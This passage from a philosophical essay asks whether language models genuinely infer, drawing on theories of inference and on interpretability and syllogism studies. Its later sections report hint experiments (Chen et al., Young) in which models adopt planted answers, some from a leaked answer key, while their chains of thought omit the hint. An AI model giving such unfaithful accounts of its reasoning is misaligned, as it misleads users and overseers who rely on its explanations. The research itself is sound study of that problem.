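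The example of the depressive shows that Kornblith's condition is too weak, but it doesn't show that the plover is like the depressive. Boghossian's evidence for including children is also rather thin. He mentions that they start saying "so what?" early and that adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. There is similar evidence for chatbots, which often write "so" and whose users complain when they jump to conclusions. Boghossian is reluctant to rely much on the mental lives of children and animals, which he thinks we don't understand very well.

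By 2018 Boghossian had also come to think he could stop the regress. A reasoner doesn't have to infer her most basic takings, because she has a vivid impression that whenever premises of a certain form are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The taking is a belief-like state, distinct from this impression, that she can reach only through the impression and not through testimony. This account fits both of Hlobil's requirements fairly well. To explain how a general taking can control a particular step without another inference, Boghossian gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The player acts on this general intention without inferring anything.

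In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Declan Smithies argues that the tennis player does make an inference, since we couldn't otherwise explain why his action is rational in the context of the game. The player just has no time to go through the premises consciously. If Smithies is right, Boghossian can't use the example to stop the regress, because the general intention controls the stroke through an inference. Smithies avoids the regress by giving up the taking condition. On his account, inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between the person's representations of the premises and of the conclusion, but the "right kind" has to exclude the depressive's train of thought.

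### What a model's "so" could show

These philosophers say little about machines. Boghossian excludes them in 2018 because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. In 2012 he quotes Philip Pettit, who argued that robots can't reason because they can't ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another and let the answer guide what they believe. Wright discusses people and briefly mentions a smart dog.

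Pettit's reason no longer clearly applies. A model with a chain of thought may write "But does this follow?" and then change its answer. Denying that the model is really asking itself something requires an argument. Boghossian's reason concerns responsibility, which the taking condition doesn't mention. If a network contained a state that represented the premises as supporting the conclusion and led the network to draw it, the network might meet the condition even though nobody would blame it for its mistakes. It might also meet the condition and still not infer, because Boghossian claims only that taking is necessary for inference.

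The table applies each account to a model that has written "It rained, so the streets are wet." None of these philosophers applies his own account to this case.

| Account of inference | What the model would need | Main difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Taking is a belief | A state that represents rain as supporting wet streets and leads to the conclusion | The state might exist but have no influence |
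| Taking is following a rule | A rule that guides the step | Boghossian doesn't analyse guidance |
| Taking is a belief-like state that rests on intuition | An impression of its own that the conclusion follows | The training text is full of other people's reports about what follows |
| Taking is part of the judgement | A judgement that it rained and the streets are therefore wet | Writing a sentence isn't the same as judging it true |
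| Inferring attaches a force | An act that joins premise and conclusion | The same words could occur in a story |
| No taking (Wright) | Acceptance of the conclusion for the reason that it rained | Wright doesn't analyse acting for a reason |
| No taking (Smithies) | The right causal dependence between representations that belong to the model as a whole | It is unclear which states those are |

Smithies tentatively suggests that a representation belongs to a person, and not just to some part of her, only if she has conscious access to its content. If the same were true of models, we would need to know whether a model is conscious before we could say whether it infers.

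The most obvious evidence that a model takes rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet might be its use of the word "so". Boghossian asks what the word could signify, if not that the speaker takes the premises to justify the conclusion. That is a fair question about a person, who has usually reached the conclusion by the time she says "so". But in a model's text the word comes before the conclusion, and it may be there only because of a random draw.

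A model can also write "The Peano axioms are true, so Fermat's Last Theorem is true" as easily as the sentence about the rain, because it was trained on many reports that mathematicians have proved the theorem. Boghossian thinks that no ordinary person could make this inference in one step. That a model writes the sentence so easily suggests that its "so" is poor evidence that it takes the axioms to support the theorem. If the model relies only on such reports, it also has the kind of second-hand information that Hlobil says can't amount to a taking.

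Once the model has written "so", a conclusion becomes more likely, as it did after "Therefore" in the letter about the rain. Perhaps the model draws its conclusion because of its own "so", but the same word comes before good and bad conclusions, and it doesn't identify what supports them. The model could be more explicit and write, "This has the form of modus ponens, so the conclusion follows." But this leads to the Tortoise's regress. Each extra line is more input, and the network still has to get from the last line to "the streets are wet" through forward passes that no line describes. If a reasoner had to write down at every step that the premises support the conclusion, no model could infer anything, and neither could a person reasoning on paper.

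We could instead ask the model afterwards why the streets are wet, and the answer will probably be that it rained. Boghossian discusses the proposal that a premise is someone's reason if she would cite it when asked. He objects that her answer may be very good evidence about her reasons but can't make it true that the premise led her to the conclusion. The evidence is weaker with a model, because its answer continues a text that already mentions both the rain and the streets, and might be the same if somebody else had written that text. Only experiments can show whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the model's original output.

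We would learn little about whether a model passes Hlobil's test by checking whether it avoids sentences like "It rained, so the streets are wet, but rain doesn't support that." People hardly ever write such sentences, so even a model without any commitments would give them a low probability. It would be more informative to let the model draw its conclusion and then undermine the support without denying the premise, for example by adding that the streets have a glass roof. A model committed to the support should then withdraw the conclusion or find another reason for it, but it shouldn't withdraw the conclusion if the roof is in another city. Passing the roof test would be some evidence of commitment, though Block's conversation machine could pass it too, with enough recorded answers.

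For that reason, we would also have to look inside the network. Researchers could search for an activation pattern that distinguishes premises that support a conclusion from premises that don't. The pattern would have to work for arguments about space-times as well as arguments about streets, and it couldn't just track shared words or a believable conclusion. Researchers could then suppress the pattern while leaving the model's representations of the rain and the conditional intact. If the model could still report both premises but no longer drew the conclusion, the pattern would have the causal role that the second part of the taking condition requires. Producing the pattern artificially should make the model draw conclusions that its premises don't support, as the superstitious man does.

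Boghossian could accept such a result and still class the network with the visual system, which also processes information in ways we hold nobody responsible for. Wright would probably ask how the network gets from that pattern to the conclusion. It must do so by a computation that runs without any further approval, and he would see no reason why the step from the rain to the wet streets couldn't work that way too. A network without any such pattern might still have a built-in rule that takes it from premises of the right form to a conclusion, whatever they are about. Some philosophers call such a step a bare inferential transition. The rule would distinguish the network from the depressive, whose habit works only for thoughts about having fun.

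## Variable chains and syllogisms: rule or association inside the network

A language model is very likely to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Millière and Buckner use this as an example of a link between one string of words and one word, which doesn't help the model complete other sentences. Modus ponens is different because a system that can apply it to the premises about rain can also apply it to premises about trams or unfamiliar things. Since both kinds of step can produce the same text, we can find out which one a model used by giving it unfamiliar premises and looking inside the network.

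### Brown cows and toy cows

Some philosophers define inference by a contrast of this kind, without requiring the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. Nicholas Shea's version is the most general. As Millière and Buckner explain it, Shea calls a computation content-specific if its validity depends on what its inputs and outputs are about. The step from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" is content-specific, and so is an image classifier's step from a pattern of pixels to the label "dog". Other computations, such as modus ponens, follow the same procedure whatever the content.

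Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set a stricter standard. They call a step from a mental state A to a mental state B a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and "nas a" isn't one of its parts. A photograph of a banana has no privileged parts like these, because we can cut it anywhere and each piece still shows some of the scene.
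2. The system has a built-in rule that leads from A to B because of how their parts fit together.
3. No other factor is responsible for the step.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the example of the rule "If X is an AN, then X is an N", where A stands for an adjective and N for a noun. Someone with this rule who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will conclude that Bertha is a cow, and the rule works equally well for a red bus. It would also lead wrongly from "Bertha is a toy cow" to "Bertha is a cow". Their account can allow for that mistake because it leaves open whether the mind's logic is a good one. But the rule must be formal. A mind that always went from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" as a fixed routine would follow a rule, but they wouldn't call the step an inference because the rule is only about rain.

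A rule linking two kinds of state is built in if, other things being equal, the system produces the second whenever it has the first. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so the Tortoise's regress never starts. A mind could also have modus ponens built in and rarely reach the conclusion, because the definition concerns what would happen without performance errors. These errors occur when another system interrupts the process or something goes wrong at a lower level, such as in the neurons.

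Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish inferences from associations by what it takes to change them. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of an elaborate prank, you stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But if an odd experiment has taught you to associate the American president with the explosion of the Sun, learning that the two are unrelated won't break the association. You would have to keep having each thought without the other until the association faded.

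They cite evidence that people make some inferences unconsciously. Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. An association would normally work in both directions, so the difference suggests that people were applying a rule.

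Buckner sets a minimum standard for inference that is meant to include animals without language. According to his survey with Millière, an animal can infer by comparing a situation with others it knows, using something like a mental map and rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. It needs neither sentence-like representations nor logical rules. Similarly, *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) counts any transition between representations as inference if we can assess it as rational or irrational, and holds that speed and economy contribute to rationality. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, also holds that animals infer, and outlines an unreflective way of taking premises to support a conclusion. By these standards, the plover that stops pretending to be injured once it knows a visitor is harmless would probably be making an inference.

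A language model could meet Buckner's standard if general procedures that respond to structure guided its internal steps, but not if it relied only on stored input-output pairs.

### Following a chain of letters

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied whether a transformer can learn a procedure of this kind. They trained one on short programs in which each line sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter. The last line asks for the value of one letter. Here is a shortened example (theirs had sixteen lines before the question):

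1. d = 2
2. e = d
3. a = 5
4. b = a
5. f = e
6. c = b
7. #c:

To answer, we look up c on line 6 and find b, look up b on line 4 and find a, and look up a on line 3 and find 5. So c is 5. The other lines form a second chain that leads to 2 and doesn't affect the answer. We could also argue that c equals b, b equals a, and a equals 5, so c equals 5. This argument is valid because of its form, whichever letters and digits we use.

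The network had 37.8 million weights and had not previously been trained on English or computer code. Wu and colleagues trained it on 450,000 programs with chains of one to four steps (the chain from c to 5 has three). It could not have memorised every possible program, because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose just the sixteen letters on the left of the equals signs.

The network learned in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time, roughly as often as by guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had found a shortcut, which was to answer with the digit on line 1 or, in some cases, line 2. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program, but in the example above it gives 2 instead of 5. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again, and it eventually exceeded 99.9% on programs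 that were not in the training set. Training runs from five other random starting points went through the same three stages.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out a tenth of the letter-digit combinations, so "a = 5", for example, might never have appeared. This network did about as well on the omitted combinations as the original network. The original network remained accurate on chains of up to thirteen steps, as long as the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines.

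Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to see how the network found the answers. For example, they could run the network on the example program and on a copy in which line 3 reads "a = 8", then repeat the first run while replacing the activations at one point with those from the second. If the network now answers 8, the value of a must have passed through that point. By trying this at many points, they could follow the digit through the network.

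In our example, the 5 would start on line 3. In the middle layers it would reach the end of line 4, then the end of line 6, and then move to the question. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy the information from one token to another. One head takes part in both the second and third steps of a chain, so the network doesn't have a completely separate mechanism for each step.

The activations at the end of a line contain both the digit and the letter that has this value. Wu and colleagues found a small part of the activations for each and swapped only that part between programs. The answer changed as expected in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for letters.

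A person would probably start from the question and work backwards, but the network can't. In this design, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so nothing on line 4 can depend on which letter the question on line 7 is about. If the network finds the value of b on line 4, it does so whether or not the question is about b.

Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all the letters from the activations at the end of each line, but the probes got the complete list right at most 8.9% of the time. They suggest that the network tracks only the relevant values, but these can't be identified in advance. It seems more likely that the values are spread over the lines, so that no single position holds the whole list.

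The network kept using the shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, the digit usually moves directly to the question after the first layer, without passing along the chain. The network uses the general mechanism only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. When program length was varied, accuracy stayed high for answers on line 2 or later, but for answers on line 1 it fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. So the network can reach a correct answer either by following the chain or by relying on the digit's position.

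### Is the learned rule a built-in rule?

The network comes closest to meeting the second condition for a bare inferential transition. Its general mechanism works for any letters and digits, and it responds to how they are arranged. Replacing equals with equals is also a standard rule of logic. (In a real programming language, "b = a" is an instruction to store a value, not a claim that two things are equal, but for these programs it comes to the same thing.)

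A rule that training has put into a network's weights could count as built in under Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition. They define a built-in rule by what the system does when it has a representation of the right form, and they set no condition on where the rule came from. Such a rule would not be part of the "architecture" as engineers use the word, because they mean a network's design before training, and a transformer's design contains no rule about equals.

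The third condition is harder to assess. When the answer is on line 1, the shortcut is largely responsible for the network's output, so the step probably isn't a bare inferential transition even though the answer is correct. For longer chains, we don't know enough about how the network reaches the answer. The interventions gave weaker signals for the later steps of three- and four-step chains. In a thirteen-step chain, the digit would have to move thirteen times, twelve between lines and once to the question, so the network can't be making one move per layer with only twelve layers. Perhaps it handles several steps at once, but Wu and colleagues haven't described the method it uses to get these chains right.

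It is also unclear whether the network meets the first condition. A letter's name and its value are in separate parts of the activations, and we can swap either without the other, somewhat like replacing one word in a sentence. But the experiments don't show whether the network represents the claim that b *is* 5 or just has two labels in the same place. Millière and Buckner leave the format open, and they also doubt that the learned rule is as robust as a built-in logical rule would have to be.

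Shea's distinction is easier to apply. Millière and Buckner consider the general mechanism a clear case of computation that isn't content-specific, and it probably meets Buckner's lower standard too. The shortcut is harder to classify. It doesn't use the question, so it depends little on the program's structure. But it is a quick rule of thumb that suits the programs the network was trained on, and accounts of animal inference tend to count such rules as inference.

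### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it added "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might just have recalled a similar sentence from its training.

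Individual units in a language model typically respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the model. Its 30 million units, called features, more often stand for something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital features together lead to "Austin".

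The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an internal representation of a US state, although neither the prompt nor the answer named one. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some required stronger activation.

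The diagram also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, similar to the link between curiosity and the cat. The model used both routes at the same time, so it is misleading to treat inferring the answer and recalling it as alternatives.

The indirect route isn't obviously a bare inferential transition, because no formal rule leads from Dallas to Texas. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a similar step, from "Apples are red" to "Apples are coloured". In their view, the step is an inference only if the person also thinks that red things are coloured and uses that thought as a premise. Otherwise it is an association. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas follow features for Dallas, but their diagram doesn't include a separate premise that Dallas is in Texas.

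It may not be an association in this sense either. Suppose we told the model that Dallas is in California in a certain novel, then asked for the capital of the state Dallas is in there. If it answered "Sacramento", one sentence would have overridden the link, and associations aren't supposed to change that way. The standard way of weakening an association is hard to apply, since the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Knowledge in the weights may be a third possibility, which works like a premise without being a separate thought.

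The model's ability to give opposites provides better evidence of sentence-like structure. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used much of the same internal machinery in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language, though this required unnaturally strong activation, about six times the level in the synonym prompt. When they replaced "small" with "hot" instead, it gave the opposite of "hot". So the operation and the word it applies to can vary separately, as the parts of a sentence can.

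These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it reveals only a small part of what happens. The substitute model is imperfect, and it copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. This is a serious gap in a search for rules, because the network that followed chains of letters used attention to find the right line.

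### All pilots are blond

A rule that ignores subject matter should work equally well whether or not the conclusion is believable. A syllogism is an argument from two premises about classes of things, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. So all men are mortal." The syllogism "All pilots are people. All people are blond. So all pilots are blond" has the same form, so it is also valid, even though its second premise and its conclusion are absurd.

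People find this difficult. They are more likely to accept an *invalid* syllogism if they already believe the conclusion, as with "All dogs are animals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are mammals." Psychologists call this a content effect. Subject matter also affects how people do on the Wason selection task, in which they choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people do badly when the cards show letters and numbers, but much better when the rule is about who may drink alcohol and the cards show people's ages and drinks.

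According to Millière and Buckner, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported similar effects in language models in 2024. They tested models on syllogisms, the Wason task, and judging whether one sentence entails another. The models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. They also tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to solve.

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave models syllogisms with the last word missing and compared the probabilities of two completions. After "Therefore, all pilots are", a model is correct if it gives "blond" a higher probability than "people", which would only repeat the first premise. They also tested syllogisms with letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The table shows the percentage of correct completions for the larger of the models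 they compared.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 99 | 40 | 51 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 30 | 31 | 43 |

The Llama and Qwen models did 6 to 11 percentage points worse when the premises were false. The two Pythia models did better, so not every model has the usual content effect. These models are all small, so we can learn little from the table about today's leading systems. Every argument in the table is also valid, so we can't tell whether the models would accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions, which is the other half of the effect.

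### Crossing out the repeated word

Kim and colleagues also studied such syllogisms. They looked for the attention heads that make GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, write "C" after "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are".

The early layers favour the wrong answer, B, because the text already contains "All A are B" and the model tends to repeat it. Several heads then detect that B has occurred twice, and another head lowers B's score in response. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where C's score rises above B's. Kim and colleagues describe this as a kind of error correction and note that experts in logic don't reason this way.

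To check that they had found the right heads, they replaced the output of selected heads with an average, which removes the information about the particular argument. Performance got worse when they did this to the heads in the circuit, but stayed intact when they did it to all the other heads and left only the circuit working normally. The results also held when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "All A are B" with "Each A is B".

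The circuit therefore doesn't depend on particular letters, but it may not follow a logical rule either. A system that crossed out the word repeated in both premises could complete an invalid argument, such as "All dogs are animals. All dogs are mammals. So all animals are mammals." Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, but crossing out "dogs" would leave the system with "mammals" as its answer. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so we don't know whether their circuit makes this mistake. On the fifteen forms they tested, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model got at least 60% right.

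It isn't clear whether crossing out the repeated word could count as a bare inferential transition. Millière and Buckner think the account requires rules that aim to preserve truth, which would exclude crossing out. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a logical rule simply as one that is sensitive to how the parts of a representation fit together. If they accept the rule that infers "cow" from "toy cow", they would have some difficulty excluding a bad rule about repeated words.

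With real words in place of letters, the circuit was still necessary. On its own, it largely restored the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Kim and colleagues also replaced the subject of the arguments, for example "pilots", with another word. This shouldn't matter, since the choice between "blond" and "people" depends only on the other terms. With letters, it made almost no difference on average. With real words, it reduced the correct answer's lead over the repeated word by 0.66 in the scores that the network converts to probabilities, roughly halving the ratio of the two probabilities. The effect varied widely between arguments.

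They conclude that world knowledge from training contaminates an otherwise content-independent mechanism. Millière and Buckner write that conflicting world knowledge can override the circuit.

### Do people's mistakes excuse the model's?

If interference from beliefs showed that a language model doesn't infer, it would show the same about people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks inference must be completely unaffected by content. Shea's work even suggests that we should expect some interference in a genuine reasoner, because human concepts seem to support both general rules and particular associations, which can help or hinder each other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could call the resulting mistakes performance errors.

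But the comparison with people doesn't show that models infer. A system that had only associations would also do better with believable conclusions, since it would have no other basis for its answers. We need separate evidence that the model applies a rule.

There is some evidence that people don't reason by association alone. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a 2011 study by Handley and colleagues, who asked people to judge either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Sometimes the two conflicted, as when a valid argument led to the conclusion that a feather is heavy. The conflict made judgements about believability slower and less accurate but had little effect on judgements about logic. So validity can affect people's answers even when nobody has asked about it, which is hard to explain if they have only associations. The result also shows that belief doesn't always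 interfere with logic. Researchers could run the same test on a language model by giving it a valid argument that feathers are heavy and then asking whether they are.

To avoid explaining away every failure as a performance error, we can try removing the supposed interference and see whether the rule then works. Using letters in place of real words is one way to do this, because nobody has beliefs about whether all A are C. The Llama and Qwen models completed every syllogism with letters correctly, as we would expect if they had a general procedure that real words disturb. The larger Pythia model completed only 30% of them correctly, so we can't blame its mistakes about real things on its beliefs.

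In a network, we can also try to remove the interference directly. Kim and colleagues came close when they left the circuit intact and averaged out all the other attention heads. If those heads only pushed the model towards believable conclusions, averaging them out should have made it better at reaching unbelievable ones. Instead, it did worse than the complete model, so some of those heads probably help it reach unbelievable conclusions. The interfering knowledge may be elsewhere, since the experiment changed only the attention heads and left the rest of each layer alone. But the result doesn't fit well with the idea of a complete logical rule that beliefs merely interrupt.

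The network that followed chains of letters is better evidence of a rule. It also had a shortcut, but when the shortcut and the general mechanism gave different answers, the network nearly always output the general mechanism's. However, that network had only one task and no beliefs about the world that could interfere.

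## An answer that leaves out the hint: did the stated steps produce it?

A system that can apply a rule doesn't always do so. The network that followed chains of letters usually took a shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and its correct answers didn't reveal this. Likewise, when a language model writes out an argument, the premises can be true, the steps valid and the conclusion correct even if the model reached the conclusion some other way.

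This happens with people too. Philosophers use "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. Moore describes a student, Trent, who believes that he should ask questions in class. He has two reasons to believe this, that Sonya will notice him and that the professor is grading on participation, but he bases his belief only on the second. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people can have good reasons for a belief but hold it because of bad ones, which doesn't make the belief false.

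According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common view is that a reason has to cause a belief in the right way to be its basis. In Kevin McCain's version, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, once we set aside any other causes that would have been enough on their own. So we could test Trent's basis by seeing what happens when the professor stops grading on participation. If Trent no longer thinks he should ask questions, the grades were probably the basis for his belief.

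The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a harder case. The evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer reads in the cards that his client is innocent of the eighth, and believes it. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows this. He can see that the argument is correct, but the crimes are so horrible that it wouldn't have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief rests on the cards alone, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows. Whoever is right, nobody could discover the role of the cards by checking the lawyer's argument, because the argument is correct.

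### A ball at the top of its path

Researchers can look for the cards in a model's case by planting them. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, when they showed that suggested answers and similar cues changed what models answered without appearing in their explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to models with long chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and added hints of six kinds. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are openly available. In Young's version, the hints take these forms:

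- A Stanford professor believes in a certain answer.
- The model itself gave that answer in an earlier conversation.
- The answer always comes first in the list of options.
- Data tags next to the question contain the answer.
- The automatic grader expects the answer.
- Somebody got the answer from the answer key without permission.

Young's hints always favour a wrong answer, picked at random. In an invented item that follows this procedure, someone throws a ball straight up, and the model must give the ball's acceleration at the highest point, ignoring air resistance. The options are (A) zero, (B) 9.8 m/s² downwards, (C) 9.8 m/s² upwards and (D) it depends on the ball's mass.

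1. Without a hint, the model writes that gravity acts on the ball throughout its flight and answers B, which is correct.
2. The researcher puts a sentence before the question: "A Stanford professor who is an expert in physics believes the answer is A."
3. The model now writes that the ball stands still for an instant at the top, that a ball standing still isn't accelerating, and that its acceleration is therefore zero. It answers A.
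4. The answer has changed, and the new answer is the one in the hint. Young therefore counts the hint as having influenced the model.
5. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the chain of thought and finds no sign that it relies on the professor. The verdict is that the chain is unfaithful, which means that it leaves out something that affected the answer.

The model doesn't make this mistake in the first run, without the professor, so the stated premises can't fully explain its answer in the second. Someone who saw only the second run would take the answer for a common mistake in physics.

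Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The rates in Young's own experiment were mostly higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall rate was 69.7% across 10,276 influenced answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for the judge and changes to the model since the earlier test may explain the difference. The table gives the results for each kind of hint by two methods, except the order of the options, which adds no text for a chain to mention.

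| Hint | Influenced answers | Judge finds reliance on the hint (%) | Phrase search and judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Professor | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The judge had to decide whether the chain depends on the hint, whereas the other method accepted any chain with a phrase such as "professor said" and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. This probably explains the large gap for the professor hint, because a chain can mention the professor's opinion without giving it as a reason, and then argue for the same answer as if that opinion had played no part. The lawyer could likewise mention the cards in passing before he presents his argument.

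The lowest rate may also be too low, because some answers change by chance. When Young only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If the same number of chance switches occurred with the hint about an earlier answer, then in 186 of its 650 cases the hint had no influence for the chain to mention. The rate for the remaining cases would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Chance switches matter little for the professor and answer-key hints, which changed answers far more often.

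After the chain of thought, reasoning models write a final explanation for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer. In 55.4% of them, the words appeared in the chain but not in the explanation, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search was crude, since it missed paraphrases and included words like "consistent" and "source", which can appear in a chain for unrelated reasons. Even so, the explanation seems to be a poor guide to the chain, let alone to what the network computed.

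### Incomplete or false?

Leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one. Someone who blames a bridge's collapse on corroded bolts, without mentioning the wind, may still be right about the bolts. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiments don't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A network's computation is spread over many units, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out.

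Zaman and Srivastava tested whether more attempts would get a model to mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was given through data tags or black squares marking an answer, extra attempts made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness may be incompleteness.

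That conclusion seems too generous. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. So Gemma could get this result even if it left the professor out of seven chains in eight. If a person gave the decisive reason only one time in eight, we wouldn't normally say her explanations were just brief.

Their other result, which matters more for the question of inference, is that a chain can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. They found this using causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through an intermediate stage from the influence that bypasses it. In the ball example, suppose we delete the mention of the professor from the prompt, keep the argument that a ball standing still isn't accelerating, and let the model answer. If it still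 says A, the argument is enough to produce the answer. We could also keep the professor and replace the bad argument with the good one about gravity. If the model still answers A, the professor's influence doesn't depend on the bad argument.

In the first case, the answer rests on the stated premises, and the professor's hint explains only why the model came up with such bad ones. Similarly, wishful thinking can lead a person to an argument that then convinces him. He has inferred his conclusion from his premises, but he doesn't know, or doesn't say, why those premises occurred to him.

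### What the chain might be doing

The steps of a chain can produce the answer through their content, as the lines of a long division produce the quotient. They can also help just by adding computation, because each extra token gives the network another forward pass and more internal activity to draw on. Blank spaces seemed to help in this way when Merrill and colleagues added them to prompts in their entailment tests. Or the network may have determined its answer before generating steps to fit it. The table shows what we should expect in each case.

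| What we do | Content produces the answer | Only the extra computation helps | Answer already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what one step says | Answer changes to match | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Replace the chain with meaningless text of equal length | Answers get worse | Answers stay about as good | Answers stay about as good |
| Stop the chain early | Answers get worse | Answers get worse | Answers stay about as good |

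Different parts of one chain may belong in different columns. A network may also do badly with meaningless text just because such text is unfamiliar to it.

Zaman and Srivastava took chains that didn't mention the hint and replaced each one entirely with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. In those cases, the answer wasn't firmly fixed without the chain. But three dots are also much shorter than the chain, so we can't tell from this test whether the answer changed because the model lost the chain's content or because it had less computation.

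In another test, they adjust the model's weights to make it unlearn a step, such as the claim that gravity acts throughout the flight, and then ask for the answer without any chain. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose loss changed the answer. Such a step therefore corresponds to something the model relies on. But the model relies on it even when it writes no chain, so the answer may have been fixed before the chain was written, and the chain can still accurately report what the model relied on.

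### Search records from the wrong maze

If only the extra computation matters, it should be possible to train a model on steps unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly and colleagues did this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The model receives a description of the maze and has to produce a path from the start to the goal.

The intermediate steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n it considers, A* adds the number of moves from the start, g(n), to an estimate of the moves still needed, h(n), and it always explores the cell with the lowest total next. In these mazes, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the cell at (2, 3) is one move from the start and at least two from the goal, so its total is 3. The algorithm records each cell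 it adds to its list or finishes with, along with both numbers. Unlike an argument in English, this record is unambiguous, and a program can check every line.

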